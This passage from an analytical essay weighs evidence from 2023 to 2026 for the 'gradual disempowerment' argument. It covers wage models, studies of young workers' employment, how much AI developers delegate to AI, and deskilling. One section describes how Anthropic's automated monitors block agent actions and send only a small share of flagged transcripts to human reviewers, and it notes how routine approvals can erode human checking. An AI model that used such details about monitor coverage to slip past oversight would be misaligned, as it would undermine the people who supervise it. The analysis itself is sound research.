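However, the model constrains the order of events. In the basic version with partial substitution, a machine's earnings start to rise first, then the labour share falls noticeably, and wages start to fall only after that. It would count against the model if automation spread widely while machines stayed scarce and wages kept rising.

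However, part of this order follows from arithmetic. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so while output per worker is growing, the average wage can fall only if the labour share falls fast enough to outweigh that growth. This is true whatever the cause, so a fall in the labour share before a fall in wages would only weakly support the model.

The order in which wages rise and fall also depends on the assumptions. Korinek and Suh consider a sudden advance that requires new, specialised computing. Wages fall at first as firms install it, then rise once it has replaced people in the newly automated tasks, so an early dip in wages need not be the start of a collapse. Kording's *Intelligence saturation* describes a model in which AI takes over mental work and people crowd into physical jobs. Wages in the model often rise and then fall, though Kording stresses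 that this is not a prediction. Stull's *How might AI shape the future of work?* (2025) describes the same model, but with wages rising again once automation is widespread.

The model is most useful for explaining why a few good years for workers cannot show that later automation will be harmless. The same mechanism can produce both the good years and the collapse that follows.

### Which series could give early warning

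In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone keeps working while wages collapse, so the employment rate can't serve as a warning sign. Real economies have minimum wages and benefits, so some of the damage would probably appear as lost jobs. But on this path, those jobs would be lost only after the wage employers were willing to pay had fallen below the minimum wage or the level of benefits.

Average wages start falling too late to give early warning, and they can hide large losses. In Korinek and Suh's model with workers of different skill levels, a shrinking group at the top can earn ever more while pay collapses for everyone else. Median wages and wages within occupations would show this sooner. The sudden pay cuts in Restrepo's model also affect one skill at a time, so they could appear in a single occupation while the national average was still rising.

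**The labour share** can start falling before wages do, but it responds to much more than AI. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports official figures showing that the US labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, before generative AI. The paper lists technology, globalisation, market concentration, weaker unions and demographic change among the proposed causes. The share fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year, so a further one-point fall between 2023 and 2026 would only continue the old trend. The earlier decline also casts doubt on the stable 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use as a baseline.

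A falling labour share is not necessarily bad for pay either. Autor and Kausik estimate that it contributed about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, assuming competitive markets. They would expect a fall caused by firms' market power to lower wages directly. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces the labour share only if AI and labour substitute easily for each other, with an elasticity above one. In that model's baseline, 10% more AI capital lowers the labour share by about 1% but raises wages by 0.35% and output by 1.38%.

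The ratio of the wage to the cost of equivalent machine work is the series that most directly tracks how close the economy is to Korinek and Suh's threshold, where the two are equal. In the worked example with σ = 0.5, the wage is 81 times the machine cost when machines can do half the tasks, 18 times at the wage peak and five times when machines can do 80% of tasks. The ratio falls even while wages are rising, unless investment outpaces automation, in which case it rises.

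In Korinek and Suh's model, AI work that costs far less than human work is a sign that machines are plentiful and people still do something machines cannot. The warning sign is AI work becoming as expensive as human work because it is useful almost everywhere. A chip shortage would also make AI work expensive for a while, since Korinek and Suh expect new computing to earn very high returns until supply catches up.

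Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by following the people whose tasks AI takes over. If these people move to work that AI cannot do, labour is still scarce in the model's sense. If they instead do work that AI also does, at a wage set by the price of AI, the economy has passed the threshold, at least for them.

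## What employment and hiring studies from 2023 to 2026 can test

National wages and employment could look healthy for years before collapsing, so several economists have studied the groups that AI would probably replace first. Most of their work tests whether employers are replacing workers with AI, which is one step in the gradual disempowerment argument. The best-known evidence concerns young Americans.

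### Young workers in American payrolls

Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2025. Using records from the payroll company ADP, they found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. They raised the estimate to 16% in November.

For the August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the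 less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

The increase from 13% to 19% partly reflects a change of method, because the newer figure does not adjust for shocks to firms. On the newer measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% about a year later.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, while departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, and total employment at the firms rose by about 6%. These data therefore don't support forecasts of rapid mass job loss.

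Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Young workers' employment growth was 18 points lower in the most exposed fifth, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 25 points. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points, and the interval then just includes zero.

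Either estimate could be the better one. AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's real effect. But if the pandemic damaged students' education and made graduates less attractive to employers, omitting that control would attribute the pandemic's effect to AI.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much smaller in a national survey, the American Community Survey (2 points), than in the ADP data (13 points). The survey estimate's interval runs from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point advantage for the most exposed jobs. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Changes to the survey's weights may explain some of the difference. Even so, the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole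 American economy.

Government records support the direction of the result. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compared industries within US states and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, mainly because of fewer hires.

### How researchers measure AI exposure

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024) by Eloundou and colleagues. That paper starts from a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. A task counts as fully exposed if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, and as half exposed if this would require additional software. An occupation's score combines the scores of its tasks. Brynjolfsson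 and colleagues use the version in which GPT-4 rated the tasks.

These ratings do not show whether AI would replace a worker or make the worker more productive. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, sorted by task and by whether the user hands the work over to Claude or works on it with Claude.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in use that hands tasks over to AI. This relationship weakens with age. Collaborative use shows no similar decline, and is associated with slightly faster growth for workers in their forties. A general slump in office work is hard to reconcile with this pattern, so I think it is the study's best evidence that AI plays some part. However, the evidence relies on one company's users and on Claude's own classification of what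 they were doing.

Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% college graduates, and people can do only two of them from home. Anything that harms graduates or remote workers can therefore look like an effect of AI.

### Danish workplaces that did and did not adopt AI

Exposure ratings also cannot show which employers use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, at 7,000 workplaces and in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs through December 2024. They compared how these outcomes had changed since ChatGPT's launch between chatbot users and similar non-users, and between workplaces that encourage chatbot use (about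 43%) and those that do not.

Neither comparison shows an effect on pay or hours, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result is the same for daily chatbot users and for people who say they save more than an hour a day. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. A researcher with a survey from a single point in time could have mistaken this gap for a benefit of AI.

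Early-career employment has declined in several exposed Danish occupations, as it has in the United States. But it has not declined faster at workplaces that encourage chatbot use, so adoption by those employers does not seem to explain the decline.

The content of work did change. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives have taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or fitting AI into existing procedures. Among all users, 85% say they spend some of the time they save on other tasks. These changes match the adjustment view's prediction, at least for the chatbots of 2024.

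### The smallest effect the Danish study could detect

A null result is informative only if the study had enough statistical power to detect the effect in question. Humlum and Vestergaard report that they can rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in early-career workers' share of employment at workplaces that encourage the use of AI chatbots. That share is normally about 8%.

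If their estimate is close to zero, the 95% interval extends about 0.33 points on either side, which is 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors:

Standard error ≈ 0.33 / 1.96 ≈ 0.17 percentage points

Smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × 0.17 ≈ 0.48 percentage points

A fall of 0.48 points from 8% is a relative fall of 6%. The study would therefore probably have detected a cut of 6% or more in early-career jobs at encouraging workplaces, if other employment there had stayed the same. It could easily have missed a cut of 2% or 3%.

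Kulveit and colleagues do not say how large an effect the gradual reading predicts. One way to derive it is to assume that adopting employers caused the whole Danish decline in the early-career share, about 0.6 points. Only 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, so the share at those workplaces would have had to fall by 0.6/0.43, or 1.4 points. This is almost three times the smallest effect the study could detect, so the study provides strong evidence against that explanation.

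Another approach starts from the time AI saves. At workplaces that encourage AI use, provide training and have their own chatbot, 19% of workers say they save more than an hour a day. If we count this as exactly one hour of an eight-hour day, AI saves about 2.4% of all working time there. On the gradual disempowerment view, employers might cut paid hours by some or all of that amount. The confidence interval for total hours rules out effects above 2%, which implies a standard error of about 1%.

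| Hypothetical effect of encouraging chatbots | Size of the effect | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| It caused the whole national fall in the early-career share | 1.4 points | Almost 100% |
| It caused a quarter of that fall | 0.35 points | About 54% |
| Employers turned all the time saved into fewer hours | 2.4% of hours | About 64% |
| Employers turned half the time saved into fewer hours | 1.2% of hours | About 21% |

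The last two rows are rough estimates. The calculation applies the time savings at the most committed workplaces to all workplaces with encouragement, but leaves out savings of less than an hour and any time saved at workplaces without encouragement.

The null result is therefore strong evidence against large cuts by adopting employers, but weak evidence against replacement in proportion to what chatbots could do in 2024. Replacing 1% or 2% of labour would be a small step in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it is about what the gradual reading predicts for a tool that saves so little time. The data behind the null result also end in December 2024, and the gap between the most and least exposed young workers in the ADP data has continued to widen since then.

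### France, Canada and the Nordic countries

In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study published in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Contract terminations have also fallen, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms, so a study that only counted jobs would have missed the fall in young people's hiring.

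The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline in hiring at about 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% drop in junior hiring for office jobs. It also notes that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate, so the French figures, like the American ones, may partly reflect remote work.

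Statistics Canada has found less sign of an AI effect. Its *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. A later study looked at hiring, which CityNews reported under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics reported in November 2026 that youth hiring also fell in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak job market for all young workers could explain that, but AI replacing beginners in exposed jobs could explain it only if the effects had spread to other jobs.

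Swedish results resemble the French ones. In ProMarket, Lodefalk and colleagues report little evidence that AI has reduced total employment, but find that it has slowed hiring of the youngest workers. Facius and Iacono studied Norwegian data going back to 2015 and could not attribute the changes they saw to AI, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*. They said it was too early to tell, and saw hints in their data that exposed occupations were becoming harder to enter.

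Changes in pay do little to distinguish between these accounts. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings in highly exposed US occupations rose after ChatGPT's launch, but Korinek and Suh's model also predicts rising pay in the early stages of automation.

These researchers mostly agree that total employment has held up, and several find weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI. They disagree mainly about how much of that weakness AI has caused. The French Treasury's review, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), concludes that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

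### Why the studies disagree

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch, and higher rates can lead firms to stop hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their 18-point estimate hardly changes. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. However, their sensitivity measure comes from events before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

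Hiring cycles affect young people more than others because people entering the workforce depend on new openings. Since 2022, American employers have both hired and dismissed fewer people. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. A general hiring slowdown could therefore reduce the number of workers around that age more in exposed jobs than in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap between more and less exposed jobs that do not require a degree, which suggests that the slowdown's effect on graduates is not the full explanation.

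Remote work is harder to rule out. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that controlling for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. In the ADP data, the same control reduces the estimate only from 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI, so they suspect the disagreement comes from the data sets.

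Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth during the pandemic, then fell by about 30 points. The fall had erased the pandemic gain by November 2022. Employment then fell about 17 points below its relative level in 2018 and 2019, so a return to normal after the pandemic cannot explain the later decline, though something else that began before ChatGPT could.

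Effects on the comparison group can bias a study in either direction. If exposed jobs and other jobs would each have employed 100 young people, but five take other jobs instead of exposed ones, the groups become 95 and 105. The gap is almost 10%, although everyone is still working. Some of the 19% gap in the ADP data could arise this way. But young people taking other jobs at these firms cannot account for all of it, because the firms' total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds also fell by about 2%.

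In the Danish comparison, the bias could hide anticipatory disinvestment. If managers everywhere stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work soon, early-career jobs would decline equally at workplaces with and without chatbots, and the comparison would show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as one possible cause of the Danish decline.

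The Danish study argues that effects on non-adopters are small overall. The 11 occupations it covers have kept a stable 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users say that AI has not affected their pay. Neither result is much evidence about beginners, because total hours can stay the same if firms employ fewer beginners and more experienced staff, and a survey of workers does not reach people who were never hired.

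The American and Danish results can therefore both be right. Exposure studies pick up the effects of expectations, along with anything else that affects office work. Adoption studies remove many of those other influences, but also any effect that adopters and non-adopters share.

### What managers report and expect

Surveys of managers can help show whether expectations are changing before employment does. They also cover firms that had no layoffs, unlike company announcements that blame AI for job cuts.

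In early 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France. Of those with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, and 31% of the users, or about 21% of all firms that size, had already seen productivity gains. A lack of uses for AI was the most common main obstacle to using more of it, cited by 38%.

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov and colleagues, covers the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, it also found that adoption was widespread but firms saw little effect on employment or productivity.

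Genre and Parpais report that French firms expect larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If the firms are right, customers would get little of the benefit through lower prices, leaving more for owners and the remaining workers. That would be relevant to the labour share, but managers' forecasts are weak evidence of what firms will do.

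The forecasts are more useful as a measure of expectations. The firms already take part in a monthly Banque de France survey, so researchers could check whether those that expect AI to reduce employment are the first to stop hiring and training beginners, before automating the work. This would test anticipatory disinvestment much more directly than comparing exposed and unexposed occupations.

### Which claims the studies bear on

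| Study | Comparison | Main result | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in more and less exposed US occupations | 19% gap by June 2026 | AI is replacing entry-level labour |
| Tucker | More and less exposed industries within US states | 12% fall in early-career employment over ten quarters | AI is replacing entry-level labour |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that do and do not encourage chatbots | No effect on total hours above 2% | Employers that adopt AI need fewer people |
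| Bergeaud and colleagues | More and less exposed French occupations; intensive AI users and other firms | Fewer permanent hires of young people, but no significant difference in total employment | AI is replacing entry-level labour; adopters need fewer people |
| *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* | More and less exposed Canadian occupations | Employment generally grew regardless of exposure | AI is replacing labour in general |
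| Genre and Parpais | French firms' reports and expectations | Limited gains so far; moderate job losses expected | Firms expect automation, a condition for anticipatory disinvestment |

None of these studies measures influence directly. Fewer openings for beginners could mean that firms depend less on people, or that they depend more on the experienced people they already employ. In the second case, influence would have shifted from beginners to experienced workers, which is consistent with the adjustment view.

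Pay is a rough check on whether experienced workers have become harder to replace, because if they have, they should be able to bargain for more. Among people who stayed at the same firm, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that real base pay grew more slowly in more exposed jobs, at all ages. This is no sign that experienced staff have gained the bargaining power that beginners may have lost. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which make up more of the income in the most exposed, high-paying jobs, so the study may have missed a gain.

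## Whether delegation at work is reducing human oversight and skill

A firm can hand decisions to AI without changing its headcount, so evidence on delegation has to come from inside organisations rather than from payroll records. Kulveit and colleagues make two claims about this process, and if they are right, the effects should be visible long before AI can do most jobs.

The claim about oversight assumes that an AI system does some task acceptably, that rival firms can get similar systems, and that checking the output takes time. If so, competition should lead firms to check each AI decision less, especially in the most competitive markets. The claim would be weaker if firms used much more AI but checked each piece of work as carefully as before, or if firms that checked less lost business because of errors. A fall in checking would support the claim only weakly, since a firm may reasonably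 check less when a system makes fewer mistakes.

The claim about skill is that firms and individuals will invest less in human skills because they expect AI to take over the work (anticipatory disinvestment). Kulveit and colleagues call this a "self-reinforcing cycle", because firms that train fewer people come to depend more on AI. The claim would be weakened if training budgets and enrolment held steady in fields that most people expect to be automated.

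Workers can also lose skill because they practise less once AI does part of the job. This deskilling can happen whatever anyone expects about the future, so an experiment that finds it does not show that anyone is investing less in skill.

### How much AI developers delegate

AI developers are among the heaviest users of AI, so weaker oversight should appear early at these companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

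IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, called "led", AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

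One weakness is that a Claude model rated the work of other Claude models. Another is that the share can rise even if people keep doing all the work they did before. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that measures of this kind don't account for how AI changes what work a company does. Suppose staff do 100 tasks, and AI then makes 35 more worth doing. If AI leads only the new tasks, it leads 35 of 135, or 26%. Some of the increase at Anthropic may be of this kind. In an August 2025 survey by Anthropic (2025), 132 of its engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise.

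Outsiders have little to check Anthropic's figures against. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually close access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, mainly to keep it from other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

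OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, includes a different measure, the share of research tasks that agents finish without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) breaks down the results by the estimated time a person would need. Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

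Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

| Company | What the figure measures | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
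| OpenAI | Share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished unaided | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Share of code changes that needed a person | None given | 88% (October 2026) |

The Anthropic and OpenAI figures show delegation growing quickly within each company. People still have to check the results, because agents working unaided failed to finish more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks. The companies' figures do not show which one delegates most. OpenAI's success rates do not measure how much of its work goes to agents, and Google DeepMind's figure would count a change as needing a person whether that person typed one instruction or rewrote half the code.

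### Who oversees the agents

Kulveit and colleagues expect close oversight to fail because AI's work will be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". Anthropic already relies on automated monitors for much of this oversight. According to IT之家, one monitor checks agents' actions before they take effect. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that this monitor had blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

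We would expect this if the oversight claim were true, but it doesn't prove that oversight has been lost. Most employers never had anyone watching each command an engineer typed, so some of this monitoring is additional oversight. To show a loss, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions get past both the monitors and the engineers, and whether that number is rising.

In 2025, the engineers in the Anthropic survey still checked much of Claude's work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their own work, although they used Claude in 59% of it. They were most willing to hand over tasks with results they could easily check, and they kept high-level design for themselves. But over six months, the number of actions that Claude's coding tool took before needing human input rose from about 10 to about 20, and design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of its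 use.

People have kept more control over goals than over methods. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described a similar division at OpenAI, where people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

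That division may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. If AI gets better at these decisions, people will have less reason to keep making them, and competition could start to affect goals as well as methods.

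AI developers are a poor guide to other employers. Their staff get new models early and know how they work. Much of their output is code, which they can test automatically, unlike a legal opinion or a hiring decision. They can also afford heavy use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. The companies also sell the products whose abilities they are reporting. Their figures are most useful for showing how delegation might look elsewhere later, if AI becomes as cheap there and its work as easy to check.

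### What supervision meant at 20 large companies

The best evidence from more ordinary employers comes from *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of more than 20 companies in healthcare, finance, retail and manufacturing between 2023 and 2025. The study found that workers who used generative AI spent less time carrying out tasks and more time supervising them.

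People supervised AI mostly by reading and correcting its drafts. Doctors and nurses at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, edited AI-written replies to patients' messages. Staff at the investment firm MFS corrected draft proposals to new clients, which AI had assembled from text the firm had already approved. An insurer planned for field agents to review an AI summary of the relevant rules instead of searching the manuals. Lawyers checked clauses that AI had found in large sets of documents.

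In these cases the firm delegates the drafting, but a person still approves each result. That person's influence depends on how carefully they read the drafts. A doctor who accepts nearly every draft unread has little influence over what patients hear, even though the hospital's records would list a human approval for every message.

Some of this supervision also predates AI. The hospital network used to send recordings of patient visits to a company abroad, whose staff wrote the notes for doctors to check. Doctors kept checking the notes after AI took over the writing. The contractors lost work, which a study of the hospital network's own staff would miss.

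Delegation went further in customer service, where several companies wanted AI to answer routine questions by itself and pass only the harder ones to people, so nobody would review most replies before customers saw them. One technology company used a language model to sort customers' questions, but had an older kind of software send a fixed reply to each type because managers could not predict what the model would write. The company valued predictability over flexibility, which is a small piece of evidence against the idea that firms always delegate as much as they can.

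Armstrong and Shah report that many of these companies feared losing their position to newer firms and hurried to experiment with AI as a result. They found no strong evidence that AI lets a firm bypass gaps in its own data and technical knowledge. They also do not report that companies reduced human review to keep up with rivals. The study therefore clearly supports the first step of the oversight claim, that competition drives adoption, but not the second, that it reduces checking.

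The study could easily have missed that second step. Most of the companies were large and long-established, and the researchers often interviewed managers instead of the people whose work had changed. Companies began discussing AI agents only near the end of the research. Google helped pay for the study, although the companies had no control over the findings. Armstrong and Shah say that the biggest changes may come from new firms that organise work differently from the start.

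### Whether people are checking less

Firms have a large incentive to check AI output less. In a survey for the AI company UnlikelyAI, British managers estimated that their employees spend 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and another 2 hours 30 minutes checking or redoing its output, according to Onrec. Checking and redoing would take up about 7% of a 37.5-hour week. A firm that stopped checking could save up to 7% of its wage bill, and would benefit financially if the extra errors cost less than it saved.

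The same figures suggest that most firms had not yet acted on that incentive. Quinn's *AI Burnout Costing UK Firms £29 Billion A Year* reports that 99% of the 1,000 managers surveyed said their staff regularly check AI output. But some of these checks are quick "sense checks", and managers may not know how carefully their staff read the output. UnlikelyAI also has a commercial interest in showing that unreliable AI is expensive.

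IT-Online reports that in a survey by the software company GoTo, 70% of employees had used AI for sensitive or high-stakes tasks, up from 54% a year earlier. These included legal and compliance work (41%) and important strategic decisions (29%). And 43% said they had used AI-generated content they suspected was poor or contained errors.

The 43% figure is the closest of these results to a failure of oversight, because these workers noticed a possible problem and went ahead anyway. It is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for human work, since people also pass on colleagues' work they have doubts about. Most respondents (77%) said AI-generated work takes longer to review than human work, which would increase the pressure to skip reviewing it.

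*GoTo finds workers wary of AI overreliance at work* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that half the employees GoTo surveyed thought they relied on AI too heavily. The survey covered 2,500 workers and IT managers in 10 countries. Like most of this evidence, the finding is self-reported. People may call their reliance excessive because they check AI's work too little, or because they feel guilty about using AI at all.

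eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated, meaning that the user handed over a task instead of working through it with Claude. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of about 250,000 conversations. Neither figure measures what people did with the results. A company may have an employee approve every automated result, and a person who asks Claude for advice on a contract may still take it to a lawyer.

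Approval may also work poorly even when firms require it. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) summarises a paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people pay less attention when an AI agent repeatedly asks them to approve its actions. A firm could then keep the same number of approvals while its oversight declined. Time spent per review would be a slightly better measure than the number of approvals, though some reviewers may be fast because they are skilled.

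The evidence shows that people are delegating more, including important tasks, and that they do a good deal of checking, which takes considerable effort and is sometimes superficial. It does not yet show that checking per task has fallen, or that competition would explain such a decline. To test this, a study would have to follow the same firms for several years and compare those under more and less competitive pressure.

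### How AI use affects skill

The evidence on skill is stronger, because researchers can take the AI away and see what people can do without it.

In Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a supervisor of AI most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

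How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Programmers who left most of the work to it generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. But participants chose their own way of working, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. The experiment also tested how well people learned something new in a single session, so it cannot show whether experienced programmers lose what they already know.

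*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) supports this result with a larger experiment, which gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of simply giving answers improved practice results even more and largely removed the harm. Using AI therefore doesn't have to reduce learning, although a firm under time pressure may prefer the version that gives answers.

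The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied four endoscopy centres in Poland. The centres introduced an AI tool that points out possible polyps, but doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the tool was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

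Deskilling is one explanation, but three months is a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose skill. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or the patients healthier. In the later period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier unaided rate. If AI helps doctors find more adenomas, something besides lost skill probably lowered both later rates. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the tool, so it cannot separate these causes.

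The effect on skill may also differ between jobs, depending on which tasks AI takes over. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated what would remain of various occupations without the tasks people already use Claude for. Travel agents would lose complex planning and be left with selling tickets and collecting payments. Property managers would lose bookkeeping and spend more time negotiating contracts. No one has observed these changes in real jobs, but the estimate fits Armstrong and Shah's finding that AI had no consistent effect on the skills companies needed.

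These studies provide good evidence that people can learn less when AI does the work, and weaker evidence that experts lose skills they already have. Both effects would matter for gradual disempowerment, because supervising AI often requires the same knowledge as doing the work. Some engineers in the Anthropic survey worried about losing the knowledge they need to supervise it. But people have lost skills to earlier technologies without losing influence over society. For example, most people can't navigate by the stars, but they still decide where to go. Losing a skill reduces people's influence when they need that skill to notice that a system is working badly for them or to take over the work again.

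### Whether people are investing less in skill

Anticipatory disinvestment would have to appear in decisions about training and education, where there is much less evidence. One historical case is from 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon be better at the job. Armstrong and Shah note that the number of radiologists has grown since then. A famous expert's forecast was not enough to start the cycle, although hospitals and medical students may never have believed it.

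Computing is a better test, because more people now expect AI to take over programming. In an October 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association, 62% of responding departments, mostly in North America, said undergraduate enrolment in their computing programmes had fallen that autumn. Anticipatory disinvestment could explain this, but so could students noticing that recent graduates were struggling to find jobs for any reason, including high interest rates. Some students may also have moved to new AI degrees, in which case they are investing in different skills rather than fewer.

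The evidence on hiring beginners has the same problem. Armstrong and Shah found that companies had slowed their hiring of junior software engineers, but could not tell whether the companies were reacting to AI's actual effects or anticipating future ones.

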